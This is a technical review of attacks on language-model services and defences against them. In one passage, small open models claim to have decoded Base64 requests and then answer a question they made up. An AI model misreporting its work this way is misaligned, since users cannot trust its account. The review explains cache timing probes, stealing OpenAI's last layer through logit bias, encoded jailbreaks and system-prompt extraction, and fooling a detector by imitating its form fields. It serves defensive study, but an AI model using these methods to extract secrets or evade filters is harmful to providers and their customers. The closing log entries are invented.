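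Sun and colleagues recovered unknown text through a commercial gateway in a small, controlled test. The victim was their own second account, and the secret was a sequence of eight words, each chosen from the same four, giving 4⁸ = 65,536 possible secrets. The procedure identified all eight words, confirming that an attacker can chain guesses on a real service. Free text is much harder to recover because the attacker has to include the right word among the candidates at every step.

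These attacks reveal text that another customer sent recently, which providers cache for about five minutes to a day. None of them recovers training data.

### The timing flaw in vLLM

OSV's *CVE-2025-46570* (2025) lists every version of vLLM before 0.9.0 as affected by a timing leak in its cache. It says that a matching block shortens the time to the first token enough for an attacker to recognise and exploit the difference. According to the advisory text in Corgea's *Potential Timing Side-Channel Vulnerability in vLLM’s Chunk-Based Prefix Caching*, the attacker must use the same server as the victim and guess what the victim sent.

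These conditions explain the low severity score of 2.6 out of 10 in the official record, MITRE's *vLLM’s Chunk-Based Prefix Caching Vulnerable to Potential Timing Side-Channel* (2025). The score is based on an attacker with an ordinary account, a difficult attack and a limited loss of confidentiality. The standard formula gives 2.6 for those values only if the attack also requires the victim to do something, presumably send the prompt. The score is reasonable for a typical deployment but may understate the risk to a service where many customers fill in the same form with medical details.

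Customers of a service running vLLM 0.9.0 or later may still share a cache. The operator can add a salt, an extra value that goes into the first block's hash, so that prompts from customers with different salts never match. Sun and Xiao detected cached text on version 0.26 when customers shared a cache.

The method works even if the server delays its reply to a cached prompt to hide the speedup. vLLM processes its queue in steps, each with a fixed token budget. If part of a prompt is already in the cache, every request waiting behind it also finishes earlier. The attacker therefore surrounds the test prompt with short requests and counts how many steps those requests take.

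On an idle server, an attacker could use four requests to test whether a known text was in the cache, with an advantage of at least 0.985. The advantage is the probability of answering "cached" when the text is there minus the probability of giving that answer when it is not, so a perfect test scores 1. With recorded traffic at up to half the server's capacity, the advantage stayed at 0.98 or higher for texts of at least 256 tokens, but the attacker had to send more requests. The test fails if another customer's request arrives during the attacker's short burst, and it covers only the server that handles the burst. The attacker must also already have the text, since extracting an unknown one would require the victim's text to stay cached through many more tests.

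### Recovering a model's last layer

Response times reveal hardly anything about a model's weights. Token probabilities reveal more because the model computes them directly from its last layer.

Just before choosing a token, a model has summarised the prompt in a hidden vector g, a list of h numbers. The last layer multiplies this vector by a matrix W to get one score, called a logit, for each of the l tokens in the vocabulary:

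z = W g.

The vocabulary size, l, is much larger than the length of the hidden vector, h. In LLaMA 7B, for example, l is 32,000 and h is 4,096. The lists of scores therefore span at most h dimensions, however many prompts someone sends.

A model with four tokens and a hidden vector of two numbers shows why:

| Token | Row of W | Prompt A, g = (1, 2) | Prompt B, g = (3, 1) | Prompt C, g = (4, 3) |
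|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0) | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| 2 | (0, 1) | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| 3 | (1, 1) | 3 | 4 | 7 |
| 4 | (2, −1) | 0 | 5 | 5 |

Column C is the sum of columns A and B. The scores for any other prompt will also be a combination of A and B, such as 2A − B. An attacker who sees only the scores can therefore work out that h is 2. With a real model, rounding errors make the pattern inexact, so the attacker looks for a sharp drop in the singular values, which measure how much of the data lies in each direction. For the open model Pythia 1.4B, the drop comes almost exactly at the true size, 2,048.

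Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024), in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, used this on OpenAI's models, with the company's permission. OpenAI didn't return raw scores, only the logarithms of the probabilities of the five most likely tokens. But it let customers add a bias to chosen tokens, a feature meant for steering the output. A large bias b pushes an unlikely token i into the top five, next to a reference token R. The difference between their scores is then

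zᵢ − z_R = yᵢ − y_R − b,

where y is the returned logarithm. The unknown total that turns scores into probabilities is the same for both tokens and cancels out. Repeating this across the vocabulary gives the full list of scores for one prompt.

| OpenAI model | Hidden size | Cost of finding the size | Cost of the whole last layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| ada | 1,024 | $1 | $4 |
| babbage | 2,048 | $2 | $12 |
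| babbage-002 | 1,536 | $2 | $12 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | Withheld | $200 | $2,000 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | Withheld | $800 | $8,000 (estimate) |

OpenAI confirmed that all five sizes were exactly right and asked the researchers not to publish the two gpt-3.5-turbo sizes. The researchers extracted the whole layer only for ada and babbage, and it matched the real weights almost perfectly. This is unusually good evidence for an attack on a closed model because OpenAI compared the result with the original.

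The attack recovers W multiplied by some unknown h × h matrix G. A model with W G as its last layer and hidden vectors G⁻¹g in place of g would give the same scores, so an attacker can't tell the two models apart from the scores alone.

The last layer is also a small part of a model. In LLaMA 7B it has about 131 million weights (4,096 × 32,000), roughly 2 percent of the total, and in the 65B version the share is about 0.4 percent. Carlini and colleagues see no obvious way to extend the attack to the layers underneath and no immediate practical use for the stolen layer. The hidden size gives a clue to the model's total size, which companies often keep secret. Neither result reveals training text or anybody's prompts.

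Almost any prompts would work, because the attack only needs them to produce enough different hidden vectors. The attack depended on the interface, and OpenAI and Google both changed theirs after the researchers reported it. Carlini and colleagues do not specify what each company changed. They recommend removing the bias feature, replacing it with a list of forbidden tokens, or refusing requests that combine a bias with returned probabilities. Hiding the probabilities alone wouldn't be enough, because an attacker can still infer the scores by adjusting the biases until a different token comes out on top. This takes about 3.7 requests per score, compared with one request for every four scores when the probabilities are returned.

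### Later work on model outputs

Low-dimensional structure also appears beyond the last layer. In *Sequences of Logits Reveal the Low Rank Structure of Language Models*, Golowich, Liu and Shetty (2025) built tables of a model's scores, with a different prompt in each row and a different continuation in each column. For a wide range of modern models, a small number of dimensions approximately described these tables. The researchers could also generate a reply to one prompt by combining the model's scores for unrelated or nonsensical prompts.

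Nonsense prompts work here because the model only has to return scores that the researchers can combine, whereas in a jailbreak the nonsense hides a request. *Provably Learning from Modern Language Models via Low Logit Rank* (2025) develops the mathematics of learning a model from the low-rank structure of these scores. Such a method could imitate a model's behaviour without recovering its weights, but it relies on detailed scores, and companies have already restricted access to those.

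*A Survey on Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses for Large Language Models* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports that recovering all the weights of a model with billions of them through queries remains impractical. A competitor can more easily train a similar model on the original's answers, which also takes only ordinary prompts.

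## Detecting obfuscated text

A filter for strange text won't detect attacks that only measure a service, because they use ordinary prompts. Respelled and encoded prompts are easier to recognise. A service can convert the text back to plain form before checking it, measure how unusual it looks, or have another model classify its meaning. Each approach works well on some kinds of obfuscation. The main difficulty is that harmless requests far outnumber attacks, so even if a filter has a small error rate, most of its alarms can be false.

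### Converting the text back first

A filter that searches for certain words will miss a word containing letters from another alphabet. Normalisation replaces such variants with one standard form. *DeBERTa-ConPara* (2026) describes a detector of machine-written text that normalises its input in a typical sequence of steps. The detector replaces look-alike letters using a table, converts typographic quotation marks and dashes to plain ones, removes accents, deletes invisible formatting characters and collapses repeated spaces. It needs the table because a Cyrillic "а" and a Latin "a" are unrelated characters in Unicode, the standard that assigns a number to every character.

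Normalisation also destroys information. Removing accents changes the meaning of many Vietnamese words, for example, so a service should normalise only the copy that the filter checks and send the original to the model. *Unvalidated Trust* (2025) recommends inspecting both versions and raising an alert if normalisation removed invisible or control characters.

To detect instructions in encoded text, a scanner also needs a decoder. *Signing the Transaction but Not the Decision* (2026) describes an input scanner that recognised look-alike letters, invisible characters and full-width letters, but missed instructions in Base64 or in the percent codes of web addresses. An attacker can also encode a text twice. To catch that, a scanner would have to decode the text repeatedly until it stopped changing and check the result at every stage, which the researchers did not test.

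The scanner also has to decide which text to decode. Ahmed, Borsha and colleagues (2026), in *Reflex-Guard*, decode Base64 before classifying a prompt, because encoded prompts otherwise look harmless to their classifier. They report detecting every Base64 attack in their tests. However, their published rule looks for any four consecutive characters that Base64 could contain, and the word "this" qualifies. A safer rule would accept the decoded text only if it is readable. A random string of 24 Base64 characters decodes to 18 bytes, and the chance that all of them are printable English characters is

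(95/256)¹⁸ ≈ 0.00000002,

or about two in 100 million. A readable result therefore almost always means that someone encoded a text.

*Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) examines a 2024 contest in which GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 held a secret protected by instructions, a text filter and a second model. The successful attacks fell into four classes. Normalisation can undo three of these (code formatting, numeric character codes and split words), but not the fourth, which relies on the meaning of the request. But in the examples for GPT-3.5 and Llama 2, the altered text was in the model's reply, which gave the secret as character codes or separate letters. To catch these leaks, a service would also have to normalise its output.

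### Counting characters per token

A filter can also look for unusual text without knowing how the attacker encoded it. Zychlinski and Kainan (2025), in *Broken-Token*, propose a very cheap measure. For a text of C characters that a tokeniser splits into T tokens, they calculate

CPT = C / T,

the average number of characters per token. Because a tokeniser has single tokens only for common strings, it needs relatively few for ordinary English but has to build a ciphered text from short pieces.

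The researchers' example is a 613-character passage from Martin Luther King's "I have a dream" speech. GPT-4o's tokeniser splits it into 128 tokens, or 4.79 characters per token. After a Caesar cipher moves every letter three places along the alphabet, the passage is the same length but takes 294 tokens, or 2.09 characters per token. Their threshold for this tokeniser is 2.92, so the filter flags only the ciphered version.

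They tested the method on about 20,000 English prompts from seven public datasets. They encoded each prompt in five ways: binary, Base64, the Caesar cipher, reversed text and leetspeak. The table shows the percentage of prompts that the filter classified correctly.

| Tokeniser | Threshold | Reversed text | Each of the other four encodings | All five together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 2.69 | 99.4 | 99.6 | 99.8 |
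| GPT-4o | 2.92 | 99.4 | 99.6 | 99.8 |
| Llama 3.2 | 2.71 | 99.7 | 99.8 | 99.9 |
| Gemma 3 | 2.81 | 99.1 | 99.4 | 99.7 |

For each tokeniser, the filter had exactly the same accuracy on four encodings. The most likely explanation is that it caught nearly all of this encoded text and wrongly flagged the same plain prompts each time. Each comparison used equal numbers of plain and encoded prompts, so an accuracy of 99.6 percent would mean the filter wrongly flagged about 0.8 percent of the plain ones.

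Zychlinski and Kainan seem to have used the same prompts to choose the thresholds and to measure accuracy. This probably made little difference, given a single threshold and so many prompts. The choice of prompts matters more, because all of them were in English and none of the seven datasets is a collection of source code.

The method works on texts as short as about three tokens, so the researchers look for an encoded phrase inside a normal message by applying the method to a small window that slides along the text. Their example uses a five-token window, but they give no error rate. A 1,000-token message contains 996 such windows, and an unusual surname or product code in any of them could cause a false alarm.

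Perplexity, an older measure of how unusual a text is, measures how badly a language model predicts it. In the researchers' tests with three small models, perplexity alone did not clearly separate plain from encoded prompts, but perplexity combined with characters per token did. One likely reason is that some encodings are easy to predict, such as binary text, which consists only of zeros, ones and spaces. Counting characters per token also takes less computation than measuring perplexity, because the service has to tokenise the prompt anyway.

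### Classifying the meaning

Gakh and Bahsi (2025), in *Enhancing Security in LLM Applications*, compared three open-source detection systems on attempts to extract a system prompt. They collected 11,000 attempts that had worked on a test application running GPT-3.5, including 5,000 with leetspeak, and added 1,000 harmless prompts. LLM Guard uses a small model trained to recognise prompt attacks. Vigil combines that model with text patterns and a search for similar known attacks. Rebuff also uses patterns and a similarity search, but rates each prompt with a general model, here GPT-4o.

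| System | Attempts detected | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| LLM Guard | 99.9% | 12.7% |
| Rebuff, with the researchers' changes | 98.1% | 3.4% |
| Vigil | 83.8% | 0.0% |
| The researchers' own combination | 98.1% | 1.6% |

Vigil raised no false alarms on 1,000 harmless prompts, but its true false-alarm rate could still be about 0.3 percent.

Respelling mostly hurt the similarity search. Vigil's search found 85.9 percent of the plain requests but only 55.9 percent of the respelled ones. When the researchers added respelled examples to Rebuff's collection of known attacks, its search found 99.7 percent of respelled requests, up from 71.8 percent. They used one fixed substitute for each letter, so the improvement may not carry over to unfamiliar spellings.

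Rebuff's rating model had a different weakness, because Rebuff inserts the user's text into a form for the model to complete. The researchers found that an attacker could imitate the form's fields so that the model rated a harmless sentence instead of the attack. This also worked with GPT-4o, and the prompt still extracted the application's instructions afterwards.

More recent tests also suggest that classifiers can cope with familiar respellings. In *PIDS-Bench*, Shire and Kim (2026) tested four ready-made detectors on 405 attacks that used leetspeak, look-alike letters or invisible characters. They also measured false alarms on 1,472 harmless prompts about topics such as security and system prompts.

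| Detector | Attacks detected in the main test | Obfuscated attacks detected | False alarms on security-related prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProtectAI | 85.8% | 90.6% | 21.6% |
| DeBERTa-PI | 94.4% | 97.0% | 80.4% |
| PromptGuard 2 | 36.9% | 32.3% | 15.1% |
| Llama Guard 3-1B | 42.0% | 48.4% | 18.0% |

The obfuscated attacks were no harder to detect overall. The last two detectors missed most attacks of either kind, perhaps because their developers designed them for broader safety problems. LLM Guard uses the ProtectAI model and caught 99.9 percent of Gakh and Bahsi's attempts with it. The model's lower score here shows how much a detection rate depends on the attacks tested.

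A classifier must also be able to read the encoding. In *Quad-State Safety Evaluation of Open-Weight Large Language Models on Non-Canonical Inputs* (2026), small open models given harmful requests in Base64 often claimed to have decoded them, then answered a harmless question they had made up. When asked about attacking a database, Mistral 7B gave a recipe for tomato sauce. A classifier that made the same mistake would let the attack through. The danger is greatest when the main model reads the encoding better than the classifier does. The mistake doesn't matter much if the main model can't read the encoding either. Hong and colleagues found that some attacks fail only because the target model can't carry out the transformed request.

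### Why most alerts can be false

Suppose that 1,000 of a service's 1,000,000 requests are attacks. A filter detects 99 percent of the attacks and wrongly flags 1 percent of the harmless requests. It raises 990 true alerts and 9,990 false ones, so the share of alerts that are real is

990 / (990 + 9,990) ≈ 9 percent.

More generally, if a fraction π of requests are attacks, and the filter has detection rate d and false-alarm rate f, the share is

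πd / (πd + (1 − π)f).

For half the alerts in this example to be real, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.1 percent. At the rates Gakh and Bahsi measured for LLM Guard, the same traffic would produce about 127,000 false alerts, and fewer than one alert in 100 would be real. Even Vigil would raise about 3,000 false alerts alongside 838 real ones if its actual false-alarm rate were 0.3 percent.

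Shire and Kim did a similar calculation for the best detector they trained. If one prompt in ten is an attack, 89.3 percent of its alerts are real, but only 7.0 percent are if attacks make up one prompt in 1,000. *Passing the Test You Trained On* (2026) reports how many attacks detectors catch at a false-alarm rate of 1 percent, because a deployed filter sees mostly harmless text. This measure is a better guide than overall accuracy, though a 1 percent false-alarm rate is still too high for a service where only one prompt in 1,000 is an attack.

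A detector's false alert rate also depends on the type of harmless traffic it sees. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026) tested detectors on records of AI agents' actions. One detector flagged 11.8 percent of ordinary harmless records but 38.7 percent of "hard negatives", harmless records that are hard to tell from attacks. An operator therefore can't predict the number of false alerts from a published rate without knowing how closely the test data resembles its own traffic.

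An alert can still be useful if it triggers another check instead of blocking the user. In the example with 1,000 attacks, a second filter with the same error rates would pass on about 980 true alerts and 100 false ones, so roughly 91 percent of the remaining alerts would be real. This assumes the two filters make unrelated mistakes, but they often won't, because the same harmless text may look suspicious to both.

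### Harmless text that looks like an attack

Programmers often need to send text that looks encoded. A web page may contain Base64 images, and many websites use JavaScript that developers have bundled or deliberately scrambled. *CASHEWS* (2026) explains that tokenisers split text with few familiar patterns into smaller pieces, which lowers the number of characters per token whether or not the text is malicious.

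*SingGuard-NSFA* (2026) pairs harmful encoded requests with harmless ones in the same form. The harmless examples include decoding a greeting in Base64 and practising Chinese pronunciation in pinyin, which spells Chinese in Latin letters. A filter that measures only the text's form has little basis for telling the two requests in a pair apart.

Some languages cause similar errors. Zychlinski and Kainan found that ordinary Chinese and Arabic text also has few characters per token. They therefore add a second tokeniser, from GPT-2, which handles these scripts so poorly that it often splits one character into several tokens. Converting each token back to text separately gives at least one character per token, so the ratio

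Σ length(decoded token) / length(text)

is greater than 1. For a Chinese greeting of three characters, GPT-2 needs six tokens and the ratio is at least 2. For English, whether plain or encoded, it is 1.

This separates Chinese and Arabic from encoded English, but the researchers did not study encoded Chinese or Arabic. It may not help with languages that use plain Latin letters but are rare in the tokeniser's data. Their words could break into short tokens while the second ratio stays at 1, which would make them look like encoded English. According to *Luminol-AIDetect* (2026), tokenisers also fragment Czech and Polish, which have many accents, more than English, and this makes detectors based on a model's predictions less reliable.

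Classifying prompts by meaning avoids some of these errors but works less well when the prompts are varied. *Cross-Lingual Jailbreak Detection via Semantic Codebooks* (2026) compares prompts in several languages with known attacks. With false alarms limited to 1 percent, the method caught 78.5 to 91.9 percent of attacks in a curated collection but missed most unsafe prompts in a more varied one.

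Classifiers also flag prompts that discuss an attack without attempting one. The best detector that Shire and Kim trained flagged only 1.2 percent of ordinary harmless prompts, but 31.4 percent of security-related prompts from public collections. Training it on 419 more harmless examples almost eliminated false alarms on prompts the researchers had written, but only lowered the rate on the public prompts to 31.0 percent. A company that offers a chatbot to security staff should therefore test the filter on the staff's real questions.

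### What a text filter cannot identify

Characters per token measures the form of a prompt, which is a poor guide to what the attacker is trying to reach. The filter would pass a plain English prompt that asks the model to give its hidden instructions in YAML or repeat a word endlessly. Even a long run of one common word has a normal or high number of characters per token.

The measure can also misclassify timing probes. The random letters in Gu and colleagues' audit of prompt caching average about two characters per token, including spaces, so the filter would flag them, but it would not flag a probe in ordinary English.

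The filter can also miss imitated control markers. If its tokeniser recognises a typed marker as a special token, it counts the whole marker as one token, which raises the average token length. The prompt then looks more normal than it would without the marker, although the same text might crash the server. A service would need to search for markers separately.

A filter can detect that a prompt is encoded without identifying what the user is requesting. In Base64, a request for dangerous instructions looks much like a request for the system prompt, so the service has to decode the text to distinguish them.

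To detect leaks of the system prompt, an operator can add a canary word to it, a random string whose appearance in an answer indicates a leak. In Gakh and Bahsi's tests, the canary checks in Vigil and Rebuff detected almost nothing at first, because the model usually left out the string when it repeated its instructions. After the researchers told the model to include the string, Rebuff's check caught between 41 and 94 percent of attempts, depending on the type. An answer in Base64 would still evade the check unless the service decoded it first.

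## Telling a data leak or server fault from a jailbreak

Decoding a suspicious prompt reveals what the user asked for but not what they received. A Base64 request for an application's hidden instructions may produce the real instructions or an invented text that resembles them. A plain request to continue a passage can recover most of a novel. To classify an incident, an operator therefore has to check which text came out and where it was stored, or what happened to the server.

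Telling these failures apart matters because they need different repairs. A software patch can correct a faulty list lookup in the server, which training the model to refuse more requests would not fix, but the patch can't remove a memorized novel from the model's weights.

### Sorting attacks by goal

The US standards agency NIST (2025) sorts attacks on generative models by what the attacker wants:

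- An availability breakdown keeps other users from getting timely, consistent access to the system.
- An integrity violation makes the system produce output that serves the attacker's aims.
- A privacy compromise gives the attacker restricted information, such as training data, weights or private documents that the model can read.
- Misuse enablement gets around the restrictions that the owner placed on the system's use. Jailbreaks belong here.

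NIST distinguishes an attack's technique from its goal. It lists Base64, Morse code, leetspeak and Pig Latin among the ways to jailbreak a model, because the model can still read a request written this way even though its safety training may not cover it. But NIST notes that many of the same techniques can also extract information, and it lists some attacks under several goals.

But an operator can rarely tell what a user's goal is. A curious user who asks a chatbot to repeat a word forever may receive a stranger's contact details, and that is a leak whatever the user intended. NIST's categories are therefore more useful in practice as a list of harms.

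They also offer little guidance on repairing a server. In most of NIST's examples of lost availability, the attack works through the model. For instance, hidden instructions in a web page may make the model begin each sentence with an end-of-text token, so the user gets an empty answer even though the server is working normally. The placeholder crash in vLLM also cut off users' access, but its cause was an ordinary programming error, a lookup in an empty list. NIST describes adversarial machine learning as attacks that exploit the statistical and data-based properties of machine learning systems, and this error involved neither. A software advisory is a better guide to that kind of fault.

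### Causes and results in the OWASP list

In August, OWASP (2026) published its current list of the ten main risks for language model applications. According to SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications*, prompt injection is still first and sensitive information disclosure second. Unbounded consumption, which covers excessive use of computing resources, is sixth, and hidden context exposure is eighth.

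The list has no separate entry for jailbreaks, and it mixes causes with results. Prompt injection is a way of attacking a system and disclosure is a possible result, so one incident can belong under both. Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* (2026) describes prompt injection as a route to harmful content as well as to disclosure.

A single entry can also cover very different events. Android Developers' *Prevent sensitive information disclosure* distinguishes text leaked from training data from details the application supplied during the user's session. Deleting a document from the application's database can stop the second kind of leak but doesn't remove anything from the model's weights. SC Media's article on the 2025 list puts side-channel attacks on a model's weights under resource abuse, so that category covers theft as well as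 outages.

Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* explains that a broader category, hidden context exposure, replaced the 2025 entry on system prompt leakage. SecureFlag's *Hidden Context Exposure Vulnerability in LLM* counts retrieved documents and tool descriptions as hidden context, along with hidden instructions.

The table applies both schemes to cases like those described earlier. The placements are inferred from the definitions and are not NIST's or OWASP's own.

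| Incident | What the attacker reached | NIST category | Closest OWASP entry in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| An encoded request gets an answer the model should refuse | Refused content | Misuse | Prompt injection |
| Endless repetition produces a stranger's contact details | Training data | Privacy | Sensitive information disclosure |
| A respelled instruction leads to most of a novel | Refused content that is also training data | Misuse and privacy | Prompt injection and sensitive information disclosure |
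| A request for a settings file returns the system prompt | The application's hidden text | Privacy | Hidden context exposure |
| A typed placeholder stops a server worker | Other users' access | Availability | Unbounded consumption |
| A fast reply shows that another customer sent a text | Another customer's activity | Privacy | Sensitive information disclosure |

The placeholder crash is a poor fit for its OWASP entry, unbounded consumption. *Shifting from Injection to Interaction* (Singh, Abuadbba et al., 2026) matches the 2025 version of that entry to two standard software weaknesses, uncontrolled resource use and excessive looping. The crash involves neither, since one short message causes it by triggering a failed lookup. The slow placeholder expansion in vLLM's Phi-4 code fits the entry much better.

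Sorting problems by the stage of a model's life helps even less. In *Data Security in Large Language Models*, Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2026) place jailbreaks and prompt leakage together at deployment and list input filters and output moderation as defences for both. That grouping suits a survey, but an operator can't use it to decide whether to change a leaked password.

MITRE ATLAS, a public catalogue of tactics and techniques for attacking AI systems, can supplement these categories. OWASP's *GenAI Security Industry Framework Crosswalk* (2026) connects 51 vulnerabilities to controls in 25 frameworks, including ATLAS. An incident record can therefore list the technique and the harm separately instead of assigning the incident to one class.

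The OWASP ranks also don't show how often each event occurs. Invicti reports that misinformation ranked far higher in the incident record than in the community's vote, and that the two matched fully only on sensitive information disclosure. To know how many alerts to expect, an operator has to count incidents on its own service.

### What companies accept as a security flaw

OpenAI says it excludes model safety issues from its bug bounty because developers can't fix them one by one. A jailbreak doesn't come from a faulty line of code, and blocking one wording leaves others that work. The placeholder crash, by contrast, did come from a faulty line, and a developer could confirm the repair by sending the same message again.

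Companies also ask whether the attacker crossed a boundary, not just whether they ran a command or caused an error. OpenAI's rules exclude code that only runs inside ChatGPT's sandbox, and Google offered its $100,000 reward for an escape from Gemini's. Meta dismissed the placeholder crash, saying users could only interrupt their own service.

A finding can matter even without a sandbox escape. The researchers obtained confidential security definitions from Gemini's sandbox without leaving it.

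Companies disagree most about system prompts. Alibaba and Baidu rated leaked prompts as medium-severity vulnerabilities, while OWASP advised developers in its 2025 guidance not to treat the prompt as a secret. Checking what a leaked prompt contains can settle much of this disagreement. An exposed access key is a security flaw by anyone's standard, but if the prompt contains only instructions about tone, the harm is mostly commercial.

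### Removing repeated text before training

Deduplication removes repeated passages from the training data before training begins. A developer can find these passages with the kind of sorted index that Nasr and colleagues used to verify ChatGPT's output. The index lists every position in the text, sorted by the words that follow it. This puts identical passages next to each other, so a program only has to compare neighbouring entries.

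The extraction studies indirectly support this. Nasr and colleagues suspected that ChatGPT leaked so readily because OpenAI had trained it on the same data many times. In OLMo's post-training data, examples were more likely to count as memorised if the data contained several versions of the same problem. Exact matching would miss those versions because their numbers and names differ. A looser search would find more of them but also discard exercises that are merely similar.

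Deduplication also can't remove everything at risk. Some of the passages that Carlini and colleagues extracted from GPT-2 came from a single document.

### Differential privacy

Differential privacy limits how much any one record can affect the finished model. Let M be the training procedure, and let D and D′ be two datasets that differ in one record. The procedure satisfies the definition if, for every set S of possible results,

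Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ.

A smaller ε gives stronger protection, and δ is a small allowance for cases where the limit fails. NIST names DP-SGD as the most widely used method of training this way. At each step, DP-SGD caps the size of the weight change from each example, then adds random noise to the total. The cap keeps any one example from moving the weights far, and the noise hides much of the effect that remains.

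The guarantee also covers anything computed from the result, including a model's responses to an attacker's prompts, whether those prompts are plain, encoded or full of symbols. None of the other controls on training data has this property.

Suppose an attacker already knows all but the last four digits of a person's phone number. A model that never saw the number would complete it correctly by chance once in 10,000 attempts. Ignoring δ, the chance for a model trained on the number is at most e^ε / 10,000:

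| ε | e^ε | Limit on the chance of a correct completion |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7 | 0.03% |
| 8 | 2,981 | 30% |
| 19.61 | About 330 million | None |

NIST gives the last value for the 2020 US Census, as an example of the large settings organisations use in practice. At that setting, the formula gives no protection to four missing digits. It still protects a random 128-bit identifier because the chance of guessing one is already so small. The limit there is below one in 10³⁰ (again ignoring δ). These are worst-case limits, and the real risk may be far lower.

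Repetition weakens the guarantee. If k records contain the same phone number, the protection for the whole group uses kε instead of ε. With ε = 1 and ten copies, e¹⁰ is about 22,000, so the guarantee no longer limits the four digits. Deduplication therefore makes differential privacy more effective, and a developer who skips it may protect each document but not a fact repeated across them.

The main drawback of differential privacy is lower accuracy, because shortened updates and added noise also obscure useful patterns. According to NIST, choosing ε from the theory alone makes models so much less useful that developers often pick large values, and the privacy they actually obtain is hard to estimate. NIST recommends testing that privacy by planting artificial records, called canaries, in the training data and measuring how strongly they show up in the model's output.

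Differential privacy protects only the training data, so it doesn't stop attacks that recover the weights of a model's last layer. It also has to be applied during training, so it can't help with a model that is already in service. For such a model, NIST describes machine unlearning, which either retrains the model without the unwanted records or adjusts the weights to reduce those records' influence. Retraining gives stronger protection but takes more computation. Attackers have recovered data that models had supposedly unlearned.

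### Matching answers against known text

A service can instead compare each answer with a collection of protected text before sending it. This targets the leak directly and is the only one of the three controls that works on an existing model without changing its weights.

This kind of comparison can miss altered output. Putting symbols between the words was enough to evade Zhang and colleagues' filter for system prompts. A filter for training data would have the same problem. NIST considers such comparisons unproven as a defence for system prompts.

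Small errors can hide copied text from the filter even when nobody is trying to evade it. If a model recites a 50-token passage and changes one token near the middle, the longest exact run may be only 25 tokens. Nasr and colleagues found accidental overlaps of up to that length in unrelated news articles, so a filter strict enough to catch the altered passage could also block ordinary writing. Allowing small gaps, as in the measurement of near-verbatim recall, catches more copies but takes more computation.

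For nine terabytes of text, an index with one entry per byte would take up 54 terabytes in addition to the text, because each entry needs about 44 bits, which rounds up to six bytes. Matching only against sensitive or copyrighted sources would make the index much smaller.

A match isn't always a leak, either, because the user may have pasted the passage and asked for corrections. The filter should ignore text the user supplied, or it will block this common and harmless use of chatbots.

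### Controls for servers and sandboxes

The cleanest way to stop typed markers from becoming control tokens is for the server to tokenize the user's message separately, with special tokens disabled, and then join the result to the token numbers of its own template and placeholders. Every placeholder then comes from the server, so the number of placeholders always matches the attached media. This method also keeps the server's own placeholders working, unlike a protective setting that applies to the whole prompt.

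Separate conversion prevents this type of crash but only partly protects the model, which may still obey forged markers that stay plain text.

Limits on input length and computing time help with requests whose processing time grows quickly with length, as in the Phi-4 flaw. Limits on the number of requests do much less against a crash. Suppose a service has 20 workers, one message stops one worker, and a person needs ten minutes to restart it. Two messages a minute would keep all 20 out of action, and few rate limits are low enough to stop that. Preventing the crash requires input validation and patching.

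Cache isolation protects customers from one another but slows replies. It also has to separate customers who reach the service through the same gateway account.

Operators should assume that a user can read every file in a sandbox and use every connection it has, so they shouldn't store secrets there. If a program in the sandbox needs a credential, that credential should work only for the user's task and expire soon afterwards. Network rules also have to cover indirect routes, such as the domain lookups and the shared package service that researchers exploited in ChatGPT's containers.

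### Why refusal training is not a substitute

Refusal training changes what a model tends to write, but some attacks don't depend on what it writes. A placeholder can crash the server before the model writes anything, and a timing attack works even if the model refuses, because the attacker needs only the response time.

Refusal training reduces leaks of training data, but the tests on ChatGPT and Llama 3.1 showed that the text stays in the weights. A developer who relies on refusals has to anticipate every way around them.

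SC Media's *OWASP’s playbook for preventing AI data leaks* concludes that nobody can guarantee that a language model will keep a secret. NIST suggests that developers assume a model with access to sensitive data may leak it. The application should then give the model only data that the current user is allowed to see. NIST also warns that a second model used as a monitor may fail on the same inputs as the main one, so adding another refusal layer may provide less protection than it seems.

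### Evidence spread across many requests

Some attacks are hard to recognise from one request. NIST recommends logging user activity so that operators can detect attempted and successful attacks, then fix the weakness or act against the account.

The respelled instructions in the book experiments are an obvious case. One badly spelled request is weak evidence of an attack, but GPT-4.1 received 5,179 attempts before its best reply for the first Harry Potter novel. A service could count requests that contain the same long passage with different instructions around it. It should count across accounts, since an attacker who spread those attempts over 100 accounts would send only about 52 from each. Developers testing an application also send many versions of one prompt, so a high count doesn't prove an attack, but it is a reason to check the answers.

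Systematic continuation leaves a numerical trace. NIST describes researchers who gave a model one sentence from a *New York Times* article and recovered more of the article piece by piece. Suppose each of n requests produces c new tokens and resends everything produced so far. The total input is then roughly

c + 2c + … + nc ≈ cn² / 2,

while the total output is cn, so the ratio of input to output is about n/2. The Harry Potter run on Claude took 480 requests, which predicts a ratio of 240. The actual figures, 29 million input tokens and 118,000 output tokens, give 246.

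Every long conversation has a ratio like this, but in an extraction run the user adds almost nothing new and just repeats the request to continue. Someone drafting a long story with a chatbot might do that too, so the service still has to compare the output with known text.

Timing attacks produce groups of prompts that share a long opening and differ only at the end, often with very short answers because the attacker needs only the first token. Applications that fill in a fixed template send similar traffic, so operators get a better signal from the server's record of which account stored each cached block. If caches are supposed to be separate, a single match between two accounts reveals a fault, whether or not anyone exploited it.

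Crashes need a different method because a worker usually handles several requests at once. The operator can split the affected requests in half, replay each half separately on an isolated copy, and keep splitting the half that causes the crash. With 16 requests, this finds a single responsible request in four rounds. If neither half crashes the copy, the cause may be a combination of requests, as in vLLM's speculative decoding flaw.

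This works only if the log contains the exact message. A cleaned-up copy may lack the invisible character or marker that caused the failure. But complete logs hold users' private text, so an operator should restrict access to them and delete them once they are no longer needed.

### Three log entries

The following entries are invented.

| Entry | Prompt | Answer | Recorded event |
|---|---|---|---|
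| A | 400 tokens, mostly Base64 | 650 tokens | None |
| B | 180 tokens of plain English | 2,900 tokens | 410 consecutive words match a published handbook |
| C | 9 tokens, no attachment | None | The worker exited and 15 other requests failed |

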